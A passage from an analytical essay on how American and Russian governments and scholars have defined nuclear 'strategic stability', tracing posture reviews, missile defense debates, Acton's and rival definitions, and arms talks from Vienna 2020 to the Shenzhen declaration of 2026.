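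Russia's inconsistency does not refute its argument about the United States, because American defenses and precision weapons could weaken Russia's deterrent even if Russia's own make the problem worse. But the inconsistency does suggest that Moscow wants the broad definition partly for bargaining, as a list of American programs to limit. In a 2019 article, Arbatov proposed a trade that would test this. Russia would accept limits or bans on its long-range underwater drones and on missiles that travel part of an orbit. In exchange, the United States would be more open about its missile defenses and agree to distinguish strategic defenses, which both sides would limit, from regional ones, which they would allow.

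## How has American usage changed?

The usual summary is that Russia broadened the meaning of strategic stability while the United States narrowed it. People who say the United States narrowed it may mean that Washington kept the 1990 aim of removing incentives for a first strike, that it stopped treating missile defense as part of the subject, or only that it used the term less. Any of these could be true without the others. Whether American usage seems to have narrowed also depends on the starting date. The new strategic framework of 2001 and 2002 based nuclear safety on good political relations, so even a modest return to the language of 1990 would look like narrowing.

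### Obama's review of 2010

Obama's Nuclear Posture Review came out two days before he signed New START. Acton counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in its main text. The review defines none of these words, but most of them appear in connection with policies such as leaving only one warhead on each land-based missile. The Pentagon adopted this policy to reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first". START II would have required both countries to take the same step, but the United States was now taking it alone.

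In *Stability by Any Other Name*, McDowell finds the same concern in other parts of the review. Plans for better command and communications would give a president more time to judge whether a warning of attack was real. The Pentagon also retired the nuclear version of the Tomahawk sea-launched cruise missile, so an adversary who saw Tomahawks coming would have less reason to fear that they were nuclear. A promise not to develop new warheads was meant to help arms-race stability. McDowell also suggests a less idealistic motive for the single-warhead missiles, since they left room under New START's ceiling for more warheads on submarines.

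A few passages use the idea much more loosely:

- **Nuclear testing.** The administration argued that ratifying the ban on nuclear tests would strengthen strategic stability. It hoped that countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would then formalize their own moratoriums and rely less on nuclear weapons. This has little to do with a Russian or American first strike.
- **Nuclear forces in general.** The drafters credited American nuclear weapons with "promoting stability globally and in key regions". New Paradigms Forum, the website of the former arms control official Christopher Ford, called the passage a restatement of longstanding American policy.
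- **Alliances.** The drafters described alliances and "broad-based political relationships" as "the foundation of strategic stability and security". This is close to Warner's third sense, harmonious relations among states.

Acton calls the United States the most consistent of the governments that regularly use the term "strategic stability", and says it frequently uses the narrow definition. That seems right for 2010, but the 2010 review also used the broad meaning, even though it fits the claim of narrowing best.

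The narrow definition covers any first use of nuclear weapons, which Obama did not rule out. Early drafts of his administration's nuclear review gave deterring nuclear attack as the "sole purpose" of the American arsenal. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, objected that this would restrict American military options and might lead Japan and South Korea to build nuclear weapons. The published review made deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" instead and kept "sole purpose" as a goal. It left a "narrow range of contingencies" in which nuclear weapons might still deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack.

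### Did the term disappear under Trump?

The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, uses the exact phrase "strategic stability" six times by McDowell's count, three of them in the executive summary. Stefanovich writes in Россия в глобальной политике that the concept disappeared from documents altogether during Trump's first term, which is wrong if he means to include the *Review*.

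Those six uses are not directly comparable with Acton's 49, because Acton counted every "stable" and "stability", while McDowell counted only the two-word term. The 2018 executive summary also contains "deterrence stability" twice and "stable relations" once, which Acton would have counted. McDowell is probably still right that the emphasis had dropped, since six mentions in about a hundred pages is not many.

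The term's meaning has changed as well as its frequency. One of the six uses is a general claim that American nuclear forces "promote strategic stability". In a more specific use, the Pentagon called it "critical to maintaining strategic stability in Europe and Asia" to correct any mistaken belief among potential adversaries that they could benefit from "non-nuclear aggression or limited nuclear escalation".

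Suppose Russia seized part of a Baltic state with conventional forces while American and Russian missile submarines stayed safe at sea. The nuclear relationship might still be fairly stable by the 1990 standard, because neither side would have become more able to disarm the other. But strategic stability would already have failed by the 2018 standard, which treats the aggression itself as a failure. The 2018 standard extends Warner's second sense of the term, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, to their allies.

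McDowell traces this meaning to Ford, who was by then an assistant secretary of state. In a 2013 book chapter, Ford had defined strategic stability as a situation in which no power has a significant incentive to use armed force against another to change their relative power. The two definitions are similar, but McDowell offers no evidence that the Pentagon's drafters worked from Ford's chapter. Ford presented the review in public after it came out, but this does not show that he shaped it.

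The Pentagon also widened the list of attacks that might bring a nuclear response to include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", among them attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, and their command and warning systems. PTV News' *Pentagon adding new nuclear capabilities, keeping nuclear triad to deter attacks* reports that Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, called this clarification "stabilizing" because it "lowers the risk of nuclear use by anyone". He presumably reasoned that an enemy who fears a nuclear response will not start a war that could turn nuclear.

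McDowell thinks the administration accepted weaker crisis stability in exchange for a more credible deterrent. He and Shanahan could both be right, since a threat can make war less likely but more dangerous if it occurs. But McDowell has the stronger argument under the narrow definition, because the policy added to the cases in which the United States might use nuclear weapons first.

The nuclear sea-launched cruise missile shows how far the reasoning had moved. In 2010 retiring it was meant to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding. In 2018 the Pentagon proposed a new one, together with a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles, to convince Russia that limited nuclear use would bring no advantage. Biden cancelled the new missile in his 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, although Congress kept funding it. The review returned partly to the concerns of 2010 by putting more weight on arms control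 as a way to avoid arms races, but Biden also declined to rule out first use.

Throughout these changes, the United States kept to one warhead on each land-based missile. The 2018 review lists 400 single-warhead Minuteman IIIs, but its executive summary does not mention first-strike incentives as the reason. American forces still met the 1990 standard on this point, even while officials used "strategic stability" to mean something else.

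### The 2023 commission

The broadest formal American definition comes from the October 2023 report of a bipartisan commission on strategic posture that Congress created. As Stefanovich quotes it, strategic stability depends on the political relations and the military balance between states that threaten each other's existence. Their relationship is stable if neither state sees a pressing need or a real opportunity to use military force to advance its interests at the other's expense.

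Fear of being struck first could create a pressing need to use force, and an opponent's vulnerable missiles could create an opportunity to use it. The definition therefore covers most of what Schelling worried about. It also covers conventional war, which the narrow definition does not, but it doesn't cover nuclear buildups. Two countries could add warheads every year and still count as stable, as long as neither thought it could gain by fighting.

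The commission only advised Congress, so its definition does not bind any administration. Still, the definition is so close to what Trenin proposed in Moscow in February 2026 that it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans hold a narrow view and Russians a broad one.

| | What stability rules out | Between whom |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Incentives for nuclear first use or a nuclear buildup | Two nuclear-armed states |
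| Ford, 2013 | Incentives to change relative power by armed force | Any powers |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2018 | Belief that non-nuclear aggression or limited nuclear use would pay | The United States, its allies and their potential adversaries |
| Congressional commission, 2023 | Need or opportunity to gain by military force | States that threaten each other's existence |
| Trenin, 2026 | Incentives for war | Major powers, above all nuclear ones |

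American definitions broadened mainly by extending the condition they describe from the absence of a first strike to the absence of war. Russian definitions also broadened, but their best-documented additions were to the list of weapons that could make a first strike possible. Negotiators who agreed that strategic stability should be "broader" could therefore still mean quite different things.

### What happened to missile defense?

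McDowell concludes that the American definition covers only nuclear weapons and leaves out missile defenses. That fairly describes what Washington wanted to negotiate about, but it is less accurate about what American officials believed.

In the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon proposed talks with Russia on strategic stability. American officials would explain that missile defenses, and any future long-range missiles with conventional warheads, were for "newly emerging regional threats" and not meant to upset the balance with Russia. In return, they would ask about Russia's new nuclear weapons, its doctrine and its tactical arsenal. Washington repeated its assurance about the balance in a statement on New START the day after the review's release. McDowell reads the proposal for talks as an attempt to move Russia away from its worries about defenses and toward the American concept.

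When a government explains why its defenses do not upset the balance, it accepts that defenses could upset it. The companion 2010 review of missile defense added that the interceptors in Alaska and California lacked the capacity to cope with a large Russian or Chinese attack. This argument is better than the one about intentions because Moscow could check it by counting interceptors, but it still does not answer Andropov's 1983 objection about a weakened retaliation.

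The 2010 review also treated missile defenses as useful because, together with conventional forces, they would reassure allies and let the United States rely less on nuclear weapons. McDowell points out that Obama tried to strengthen stability by reducing the role of nuclear weapons, but in doing so relied more on the weapons that Russia considered most destabilizing.

American planners also took other countries' defenses into account. In the 2018 review, they wanted the low-yield submarine warhead partly because it could "penetrate adversary defenses", and a new air-launched cruise missile because adversaries' air defenses kept improving. Moscow gives much the same reason for its own new missiles, though the parallel is imperfect because the defenses that concerned American planners did not shield a whole country.

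So the United States never quite dropped defenses from the theory. It argued that its own did not matter to Russia because they were aimed at North Korea and Iran. That argument weakened in stages:

- **December 2016.** Congress removed the word "limited" from the missile defense policy it had adopted in 1999.
- **January 2019.** Presenting his administration's Missile Defense Review, Trump promised to be able to destroy any missile fired at the United States from anywhere. The review itself was more careful. It directed homeland defenses at "rogue states" and relied on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China, a division that Congress wrote into law that December.
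- **October 2022.** Biden's Missile Defense Review kept this division. It also recognized that strategic offensive and defensive arms are interrelated, which was Moscow's old formula, though without offering any limits.
- **October 2023.** The congressional commission recommended defenses able to stop "coercive" attacks by Russia and China, meaning attacks much smaller than an all-out strike.
- **January 2025.** Trump's order for what became the Golden Dome extended the aim to peer adversaries.

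The old reason therefore described declared American policy until January 2025, with some wavering in 2016 and 2019. Reducing the Golden Dome to a defense against a surprise attack on American leaders would not make it true again, because Russia and China are the countries best able to carry out such an attack. Trump's order also committed the United States to guaranteeing its own second-strike capability, which clearly follows the logic of 1990, at least as it applied to American forces.

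The term itself returned in the second Trump administration. Lukyanov (2025), in *Washington No Longer Sees Russia As Mordor*, writes that the December 2025 National Security Strategy broke sharply with earlier ones. It listed reestablishing strategic stability with Russia among the reasons to end the war in Ukraine quickly. Another passage called for strategic stability across Eurasia and a lower risk of war between Russia and European states. This broad use of the term falls between Warner's second and third senses. The strategy also called for the Golden Dome, but did not explain why Russia would consider the relationship more stable once it was built.

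## Should strategic stability be defined narrowly or broadly?

Governments use "strategic stability" so loosely that Acton compares the Russian use of it to "diplomatic spackling paste". Some scholars would limit the term to the fear of a first strike, others would extend it to the danger of war in general, and a few think it does more harm than good. Acton admits that any choice of definition is partly arbitrary. He judges a definition by whether it is clear enough to at least show people what they disagree about.

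### Acton's definition

Acton considers a deterrence relationship stable if neither side "has or perceives an incentive to change its force posture" out of concern that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Force posture covers the weapons a country has, where it keeps them and how ready they are. Acton also includes the decision to use them.

People usually define strategic stability as crisis stability plus arms-race stability. Acton thinks these are the same problem on different timescales, because a government that fears a nuclear attack can respond in several ways, some of which take longer than others.

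| Time needed | Possible response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Use nuclear weapons | None, though both superpowers planned for it |
| Hours to days | Raise alert levels or disperse forces | In August 1978 the United States dispersed aircraft from five bases after two Soviet missile submarines came close to its east coast |
| Months to years | Move existing weapons | Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba in 1962 |
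| Years | Build more or better weapons | The Soviet long-range buildup that Khrushchev approved in 1962 |

Acton's definition counts only responses to this fear as instability. It excludes building missiles for prestige and planning to use nuclear weapons if a conventional war is being lost. The narrow definition, the first of Warner's senses, does count the second as instability.

One reason Acton leaves it out is that the remedies differ. A government that fears a first strike needs forces that can survive one, better warning and reliable communication with its opponent. A weak country that relies on nuclear threats against a stronger neighbor may need a better conventional balance, or a promise that nobody will try to overthrow its government.

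The other reason is that the remedies can conflict. Some American strategists want the United States to be able to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces, so that a leader facing conventional defeat could not use them to make Washington back down. They accept that the adversary might become quicker to fire, but expect the overall risk of nuclear use to fall. If strategic stability covers every motive for first use, these strategists and their critics can both claim to be promoting it. Under Acton's definition, the strategists must admit they would give up some stability in exchange for something else. This seems to me the best argument for a narrow definition, and it holds whichever side is right about the policy.

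Acton's definition restricts the motive but not the type of weapon. Early in the Cold War, a nuclear first strike was the only plausible way to blunt a nuclear attack. Some governments now also fear conventional missiles and missile defenses, so Acton includes conventional counterforce. He includes it "whether or not" the fears "are technically justified", because a mistaken fear can still lead a government to act.

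### Do weapons cause wars?

C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray, in a chapter of Colby and Gerson's volume, call narrow definitions "weapons-oriented" and argue for a "holistic" one. They define strategic stability as the overall condition of the international system, of which the military balance is only one part. The American–Soviet nuclear balance barely changed between 1988 and 1989, yet Europe was plainly unstable in the autumn of 1989 because nobody could safely predict how Moscow would react as its allies' governments fell. The European military balance also changed little between 1911, when diplomats settled a crisis over Morocco, and 1914, when they failed to settle the one that followed the assassination of Franz Ferdinand.

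In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) examines the wars that shaped Schelling's generation and finds little evidence that surprise attacks, accidents or arms races have been the main causes of modern wars. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised American commanders, but it followed American demands on Japan that both governments understood would make war very likely. Gavin also points out that the superpowers reached an understanding over Germany in 1963, when the United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage. Détente fell apart in the 1970s, after the arms treaties had supposedly made the relationship stable.

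Of his examples, the hardest to reconcile with the narrow definition is the SS-20, a Soviet missile that could reach Western Europe. It was hard to destroy because it was mobile, and American negotiators had listed mobility as a stabilizing quality. Yet its deployment helped bring on the last great crisis of the Cold War.

Arbatov adds to this evidence, although he favors a narrow definition. He thinks the danger of nuclear war was much greater in 2019 than in the late 1980s, even though the nuclear balance had improved by the 1990 criteria.

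Acton accepts nearly all of this. He agrees that the main causes of war are political, and says that supporters of strategic stability never claimed otherwise. They are concerned with what happens once relations have broken down. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, China's defense minister, Lin Biao, put the country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. The conflict had political causes, but China's fear for its nuclear forces gave it another reason to make a dangerous move.

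Advocates of the narrow and broad definitions disagree less about the causes of war than they appear to. Walton and Gray accept that the military balance is sometimes the most important factor in keeping the peace. The two sides still disagree about how much force posture matters during a political crisis. The record of alerts shows that it matters somewhat, but nobody knows how much, because no government has ever used a nuclear weapon for fear of being struck first. Gavin is right that the historical evidence is thin, but many of the claims he refutes are stronger than the narrow definition requires.

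The holistic definition has a different weakness. If a relationship is stable only when all the conditions for peace are present, a government that learns its relationship is unstable knows that war is possible but not what to do about it. Walton and Gray concede that efforts to assess stability are unreliable, and that believing a relationship is stable may lead a leader to take more risks. They would keep strategic stability as an ideal against which to judge real conditions, but most thoughtful observers in 1914 badly misjudged the conditions of their time.

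### New weapons and more nuclear powers

Another group of writers wants to broaden the term because the world has changed. In the United States, Ford still asks for a "more capacious definition" in New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. In Russia, Suslov thinks that the 1990 understanding is rapidly becoming obsolete, for three reasons:

- **Other weapons can now do strategic damage.** Suslov's main example is cyber technology. Karaganov goes further, and thinks it highly likely that cyber weapons will come to play the role of weapons of mass destruction, as MEMRI (2023) quotes him.
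- **Numbers matter less.** Hypersonic missiles can inflict unacceptable damage however many nuclear weapons or interceptors the other side has.
- **The relationship is no longer bilateral.** Suslov expects that China could catch up with Russian and American strategic nuclear forces by the 2030s if it chose to.

The point about cyber weapons combines two dangers. A cyberattack that blinds an early warning system threatens a country's ability to retaliate, so it already falls under the narrow definition. An attack that cuts power to several cities might do terrible damage but leave nuclear forces untouched. To count that attack as a threat to strategic stability, Suslov would have to redefine stability as the avoidance of great harm rather than the security of each side's deterrent.

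His point about hypersonic missiles is no reason to abandon the narrow definition. If a few surviving missiles are certain to get through, a first strike becomes less attractive. This is an argument against parity and warhead counts, which are only ways of measuring stability.

The growing number of nuclear powers is a harder problem. Zolotarev warns that applying the existing approach to China could lead to the absurd demand that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all have equal arsenals. But that demand follows only if stability requires parity, and under the narrow definition it does not. Colby sees no logical reason why a world of several nuclear powers should be unstable, because a force that can survive an attack and retaliate still deters when it faces two opponents.

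That works as long as the opponents attack separately. If two of them might attack together, a country needs a force large enough to survive both. Each opponent then faces a force larger than the country would need against that opponent alone, and may build up in response. Three countries could therefore have trouble finding force levels that satisfy them all. This is a serious problem for arms control, but the fear involved is the one Acton describes, so the same definition still applies, with different calculations.

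### The case against the term

In 1988 Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter rejected the concept because they thought it falsely assumed that a country's main motive for attacking "springs simply from a misunderstanding that the other side might attack" (quoted in Acton). Wohlstetter's objection carries some weight because his study of bomber bases had done much to start the discussion.

In *Strategic Stability in the Cold War*, Yost (2011) mainly criticizes American models of stability and does not quite call for dropping the term. He thinks peace between the superpowers owed more to their dominance over other states and their fear of nuclear war. He illustrates that fear with a 1972 Soviet exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev had to press a button to launch a retaliation. A Soviet general later recalled that Brezhnev's hand trembled and that he asked several times whether it was only an exercise.

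Acton replies that this fear restrained the two governments because neither believed it could escape devastation by striking first. If Brezhnev had thought that a first strike would save most of his country, the same fear might have pushed him to order one. Acton's argument is logically persuasive, but Yost rightly notes that too few Soviet documents are open to show how Soviet leaders reasoned.

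The most thorough skeptic, the Russian arms control specialist Pavel Podvig (2012), argues that the concept has "virtually no practical value" because governments choose its key numbers arbitrarily. In the early 1980s, American intelligence agencies estimated that after a surprise Soviet attack, the surviving missiles or bombers in any one of the three parts of the American force could destroy about 70 percent of the Soviet Union's economic value. Washington worried this might not be enough. A Soviet document from the late 1980s estimated that a Soviet retaliation would destroy about 80 targets in the United States, and its drafters seemed to think this was plenty.

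The figures Zolotarev collects are just as inconsistent. McNamara thought it would take 400 to 500 one-megaton warheads to kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 70 percent of its industry. American studies in the 1950s had found that a country hit by 50 nuclear weapons could lose 40 percent of its people and 60 percent of its industry.

Podvig also thinks that politics decides which threats count. In the late 1970s Americans argued fiercely about whether Soviet missiles could destroy the planned MX missile, and considered moving it around the country to protect it. A few years later the United States put the missile in silos that were as vulnerable as before, and the controversy ended. Podvig believes Washington and Moscow agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972 because they had already concluded that the defenses would not work.

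This criticism weakens calculations of stability more than it does Acton's definition, which sets no minimum number of surviving warheads. But it exposes a problem with the word "perceives". If, for political reasons, a government stops worrying about its silos, the relationship becomes more stable under Acton's definition, even though no weapon has changed. A government can also claim a fear it does not have, so analysts would do better to look at what it does with its forces than at what its officials say. Payne and Dodge (2021), in *The Strategic Stability Dialogue*, suspect Russia and China of this kind of insincerity and call their professed commitment to strategic stability "hollow virtue-signaling".

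Podvig's strongest argument concerns long lists of factors. He notes that, besides missile defense, people keep adding weapons in space, conventional strategic weapons, cruise missiles, warheads that a country could put back on its missiles, and the balance of conventional forces. If negotiators had an independent 80 percent chance of settling each of these six issues, they would have only a 26 percent chance of settling them all. Under Moscow's formula about "all factors," the list could grow longer still.

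But a long list can also help, because it gives negotiators more to trade. Arbatov proposed that Russia limit its underwater drones in exchange for American openness about missile defense, which would be impossible if negotiators could discuss only one kind of weapon. A long list causes problems when a government treats it as conditions the other side must meet before any agreement, rather than as an agenda.

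Podvig proposes relationships in which countries consciously leave such threats out of their security calculations. He admits that this would be hard to achieve, and it is probably harder than most of the treaties he criticizes.

### Does a definition have to work in a treaty?

Arbatov's reading of the 1990 statement has a practical advantage because inspectors can count warheads on missiles and missiles in silos. They cannot verify incentives, which Acton's definition depends on, or the harmonious relations in the holistic definition, so neither would work as a treaty article. But negotiators can use a definition to decide which weapons to limit without writing it into the treaty. Acton's definition suggests limiting vulnerable missiles with many warheads, while the holistic one could justify limits on almost any weapon.

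Governments do not need to share a definition of strategic stability to sign a treaty. Yost cites the former American diplomat Avis Bohlen, who found that the superpowers agreed on treaties even though the Soviet Union never fully accepted the American idea of mutual vulnerability. But *Negotiating Primacy* argues that the lack of a common idea gave the better-placed side an opportunity, which the United States used in the START talks.

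Acton thinks the treaties helped only modestly. Survivable forces did more for crisis stability, and each superpower originally decided to build them on its own. A government can therefore use the narrow definition to guide its own choices even if its rival rejects that definition. Suslov doubts that limits on nuclear forces can still reliably reduce the risk of nuclear war, so he cares less whether a definition suits a treaty.

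### A conventional missile that can hit a silo

In the earlier example, countries A and B each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos. With nuclear weapons alone, A would use up its whole force to destroy 50 of B's silos. Suppose A also has 200 accurate conventional missiles, and it takes four of them to destroy a silo. A can then destroy 50 silos and keep all 100 of its nuclear warheads, so putting only one warhead on each missile no longer protects B.

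If B also has 100 warheads on submarines at sea, it would have 150 left after the attack, and A would gain much less.

| Definition | Does A's new missile weaken stability? |
|---|---|
| The 1990 meaning, as Arbatov reads it | Yes, if it could take away much of B's ability to retaliate |
| Acton's definition | Yes, if it gives either side a reason, real or perceived, to change its force posture for fear of nuclear first use |
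| The narrow definition | Yes in the same cases, and also if it could help A win a conventional war that B would answer with nuclear weapons |
| No incentive for major powers to fight, as Trenin proposed in 2026 | Only if it makes a war more attractive; it could also deter one |
| The holistic definition of Walton and Gray | It depends on relations between A and B |
| Podvig's view | The answer will follow the politics of the moment |

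Acton's wording is slightly awkward here because it covers the conventional missile only indirectly. He defines stability by the fear that an adversary might use *nuclear* weapons first, and an attack with conventional missiles alone would not be nuclear use. But B may launch its nuclear missiles early to avoid losing them to such an attack, and A, knowing this, has reason to fear nuclear first use by B. If Acton had written "attack its nuclear forces first", the definition would cover the case directly and better match his argument about conventional weapons.

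For those who put politics first, it matters a great deal who owns a missile. A British missile that could hit an American silo would worry hardly anyone in Washington. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, expects new military technology to reinforce stability if the United States and its allies have it. That may be a reasonable judgment about who is likely to start a war, but a Russian official using the same reasoning would reach the opposite conclusion about the same technology.

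Under the 1990 definition, much of the disagreement is about facts. Suslov accepts that Russia's concern about precision weapons fully fits that definition in theory. But he doubts that such weapons could destroy a significant part of a strategic nuclear force, especially in the early 2010s, and believes Moscow was mainly trying to prevent a general military imbalance. An American who agreed with him about the definition could test whether the weapons pose this threat by asking how many missiles it takes to destroy a silo and how many Russian warheads would be outside silos.

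## Did later talks restore a common definition?

After 2019, Washington and Moscow tried three more times to discuss strategic stability, in Vienna, in Geneva and, with China, in Shenzhen, but none of these attempts produced a definition. The two countries came closest in Geneva in September 2021, when they found a way to describe which weapons and actions belonged in the discussion.

### Vienna, 2020

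Ryabkov and the American envoy Marshall Billingslea met in Vienna on June 22, 2020, less than eight months before New START was due to expire. Billingslea wanted its successor to cover all nuclear warheads, including tactical ones, and to include China, which had declined to attend the talks. Ryabkov proposed that the two countries work out a new "security equation" covering every factor that affects strategic stability.

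Both governments wanted an agreement broader than New START. Washington wanted it to cover more nuclear weapons and a third country, while Moscow wanted it to cover other kinds of weapons.

With the "security equation", Russia turned its formula about "all factors" into an agenda. The word "equation" improved on a bare list because it implied that one factor could offset another, so that Russia might give up some heavy missiles if the United States gave up some interceptors. But the two sides would have had to agree on how many missiles an interceptor was worth, and the talks never reached that question. By October the two sides were arguing only about a one-year extension of New START and a freeze on warheads, and they could not agree on how to verify the freeze.

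Biden and Putin extended New START for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired. Russia accepted the extension without any new limits on missile defense or conventional weapons. Its insistence on considering "all factors" applied to further reductions but evidently not to keeping existing limits.

### The working groups of September 2021

On June 16, 2021, Biden and Putin met in Geneva and issued a joint statement on strategic stability. The three-paragraph statement uses the term only in its title and in the name of a new Strategic Stability Dialogue. The presidents listed as shared goals predictability in the strategic sphere, a lower risk of armed conflict and a lower threat of nuclear war. Reducing the risk of armed conflict goes beyond concern about a first strike and is close to Warner's second sense of the term.

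The delegations met in July and again on September 30, when they agreed to set up two working groups:

- Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control
- Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects

In 2021 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control and a Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects. Neither name contains the word "nuclear", which suited Moscow. The first was broad enough for the United States to raise all warheads, including tactical ones. The second contained the main compromise over scope, because "capabilities" let Russia raise missile defenses and conventional precision strike, and "actions" let either side raise cyberattacks or tests of anti-satellite weapons.

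The second group's name also offered a test for which weapons to include, based on what they could do. A cruise missile that can destroy an early warning radar would qualify even with a conventional warhead. A short-range missile that can only hit an ammunition depot near the front would not. A Russian and an American could have applied this test without first agreeing on a list of weapons.

But the name did not specify what the strategic effect had to be on. It could have meant an effect on a country's ability to retaliate, which would have extended the 1990 concept to new weapons without changing the condition it described. A broader reading, closer to Suslov's view of strategic damage, would have covered any very large effect on a country, including an attack on a power grid. The groups had little time to settle this, and they published no results.

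### The drafts of December 2021

On December 17, 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, the Russian Foreign Ministry published two drafts, a treaty with the United States and an agreement with NATO. The main demands were:

- **NATO.** The alliance would admit no more members, including Ukraine, and would withdraw forces it had stationed in other European countries since May 1997.
- **Missiles.** Neither the United States nor Russia would place land-based intermediate-range missiles abroad, or anywhere at home from which they could hit the other's territory.
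- **Nuclear weapons.** Each would bring home any nuclear weapons it kept in other countries.
- **Bombers and warships.** Each would keep heavy bombers and surface warships out of areas from which they could attack the other.

The provisions on missiles and bombers fit the narrow definition reasonably well, since they concern warning time. The demands about NATO belong to Warner's third sense, harmonious relations among states, although Russia made them with an army on a neighbor's border. Neither draft set a specific limit on missile defenses, which was Moscow's oldest complaint.

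In its written reply of January 2022, the Biden administration refused to close NATO to new members but offered to discuss missiles. It suggested letting Russia check that the interceptor sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, in return for similar access to two missile bases in Russia. Washington was willing to negotiate the Russian proposals that affected the risk of a first strike, but Moscow insisted that they were part of a package with its proposals on the political order in Europe.

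The United States and Russia held three meetings of the dialogue under Biden, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The third, in January 2022, dealt with the Russian drafts. The United States broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine that February.

Washington's decision also shows that the United States, like Russia, made talks on strategic stability depend on political relations. China did the same when it declined to continue nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The two countries last met on the subject in November 2023.

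### How New START ended

Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits, so the main loss was in verification. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the suspension also ended the regular exchange of data.

Putin's stated reasons were mostly political. He argued that the West was seeking Russia's strategic defeat and had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, so it was absurd to let Americans inspect such sites. He also wanted British and French nuclear forces taken into account. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he said earlier treaties dated from a "climate of trust" that no longer existed. He was arguing that relations with the United States were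 too bad for a treaty, whereas George W. Bush had argued in 2001 that they were too good for a Cold War one. Both arguments made limits on strategic weapons depend on good or bad relations, although countries have more reason to fear a first strike when they are enemies.

On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, provided that the United States did the same and took no steps to upset the balance. He singled out American plans for missile defense, including interceptors in space. The offer included no inspections. It still concerned numbers of nuclear weapons, and Russia was willing to make it without first settling "all factors".

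In October 2025, Trump told reporters that Putin's proposal to keep observing New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired sounded like a good idea, but his administration did not take it up. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. According to RTVE, the administration justified this by calling the treaty obsolete because it did not include China. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and that there was no dialogue in which to negotiate one.

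Russian officials have described the American response differently. Ryabkov told News.ru in August 2026 that Washington had rejected the offer, and that accepting it could have avoided the current lack of "predictability and restraint", TASS reported. Putin said on October 1 that Russia was open to talks on strategic arms but had received no answer to its proposals, according to the business daily Vedomosti. Both could be right if the Americans let the limits lapse without ever formally replying.

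### Ryabkov's conditions

Ryabkov said repeatedly in 2026 that the two countries had no dialogue on strategic stability. In June he noted signals that Washington might discuss some aspects of it with Russia alone. But he said productive talks would first require noticeable changes in American policy toward Russia, and that there had been none. He also said Britain and France must join any future discussion, according to the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. In August he repeated the demand to consider "all factors".

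Moscow had thus set conditions on which weapons to discuss, which countries to include, and how the United States treated Russia. Washington wants to add China, which cooperates with Russia, to the talks, and Moscow wants to add two American allies. Meeting both demands would bring in five governments, none of which has agreed with the others on what strategic stability means.

On October 20 Ryabkov told reporters that he did not see the conditions for resuming dialogue. The only contacts on arms control were occasional meetings between senior officials at events such as the Conference on Disarmament and the UN General Assembly, according to the state broadcaster Vesti. Ryabkov still hoped that direct contacts would resume.

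### The Shenzhen declaration

A month later Trump, Putin and Xi met on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. On November 19, 2026, they issued a "Declaration toward Peace" of just over 200 words. In its introduction, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security". Its four numbered points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum products, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. In the last, they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

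All three governments published the text. The versions differ mainly in the order in which they list the leaders and countries, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026).

| | June 1990 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States, Soviet Union | United States, Russia, China |
| Strategic stability | An aim of future talks, undefined, with issues and measures attached | A general commitment, undefined |
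| Reductions | Further cuts, with fewer warheads on each missile or bomber | None |
| First strike | Remove incentives for it | No mention |
| Offense and defense | Seek an "appropriate relationship" | No mention |
| Predictability | Yearly exchange of planned numbers | No mention |
| Accidents and miscalculation | Seek further measures | Presumably part of the dialogue on nuclear risks |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Other states should help prevent it | A subject of the dialogue |
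| Timing of talks | Consultations to begin once START I was signed | No date |

Neither the 1990 statement nor the Shenzhen declaration defines strategic stability. Readers of the 1990 statement can infer much of what the term meant from the measures around it, as Arbatov did. They can't do this with the Shenzhen declaration, where the term appears three points before the first mention of nuclear weapons. The same paragraph pairs it with "international security", as Lavrov had done in 2011, so it is unclear whether the leaders meant the two terms to refer to the same thing.

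"Maintaining" is also a strange verb, because it implies that strategic stability already existed. Three months before the summit, Ryabkov had complained that the strategic sphere lacked adequate predictability and restraint. In 1990 the two governments wanted to "ensure" and "enhance" strategic stability, which implied that there was work to do.

The sentence about nuclear war describes only the consequences of such a war, so it does not restore a common definition of strategic stability. Schelling's householder and burglar also agree that a shooting would be bad, yet each may shoot first for fear that the other will. The 1990 statement at least named the kinds of weapons that make striking first attractive.

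### One phrase, three agendas

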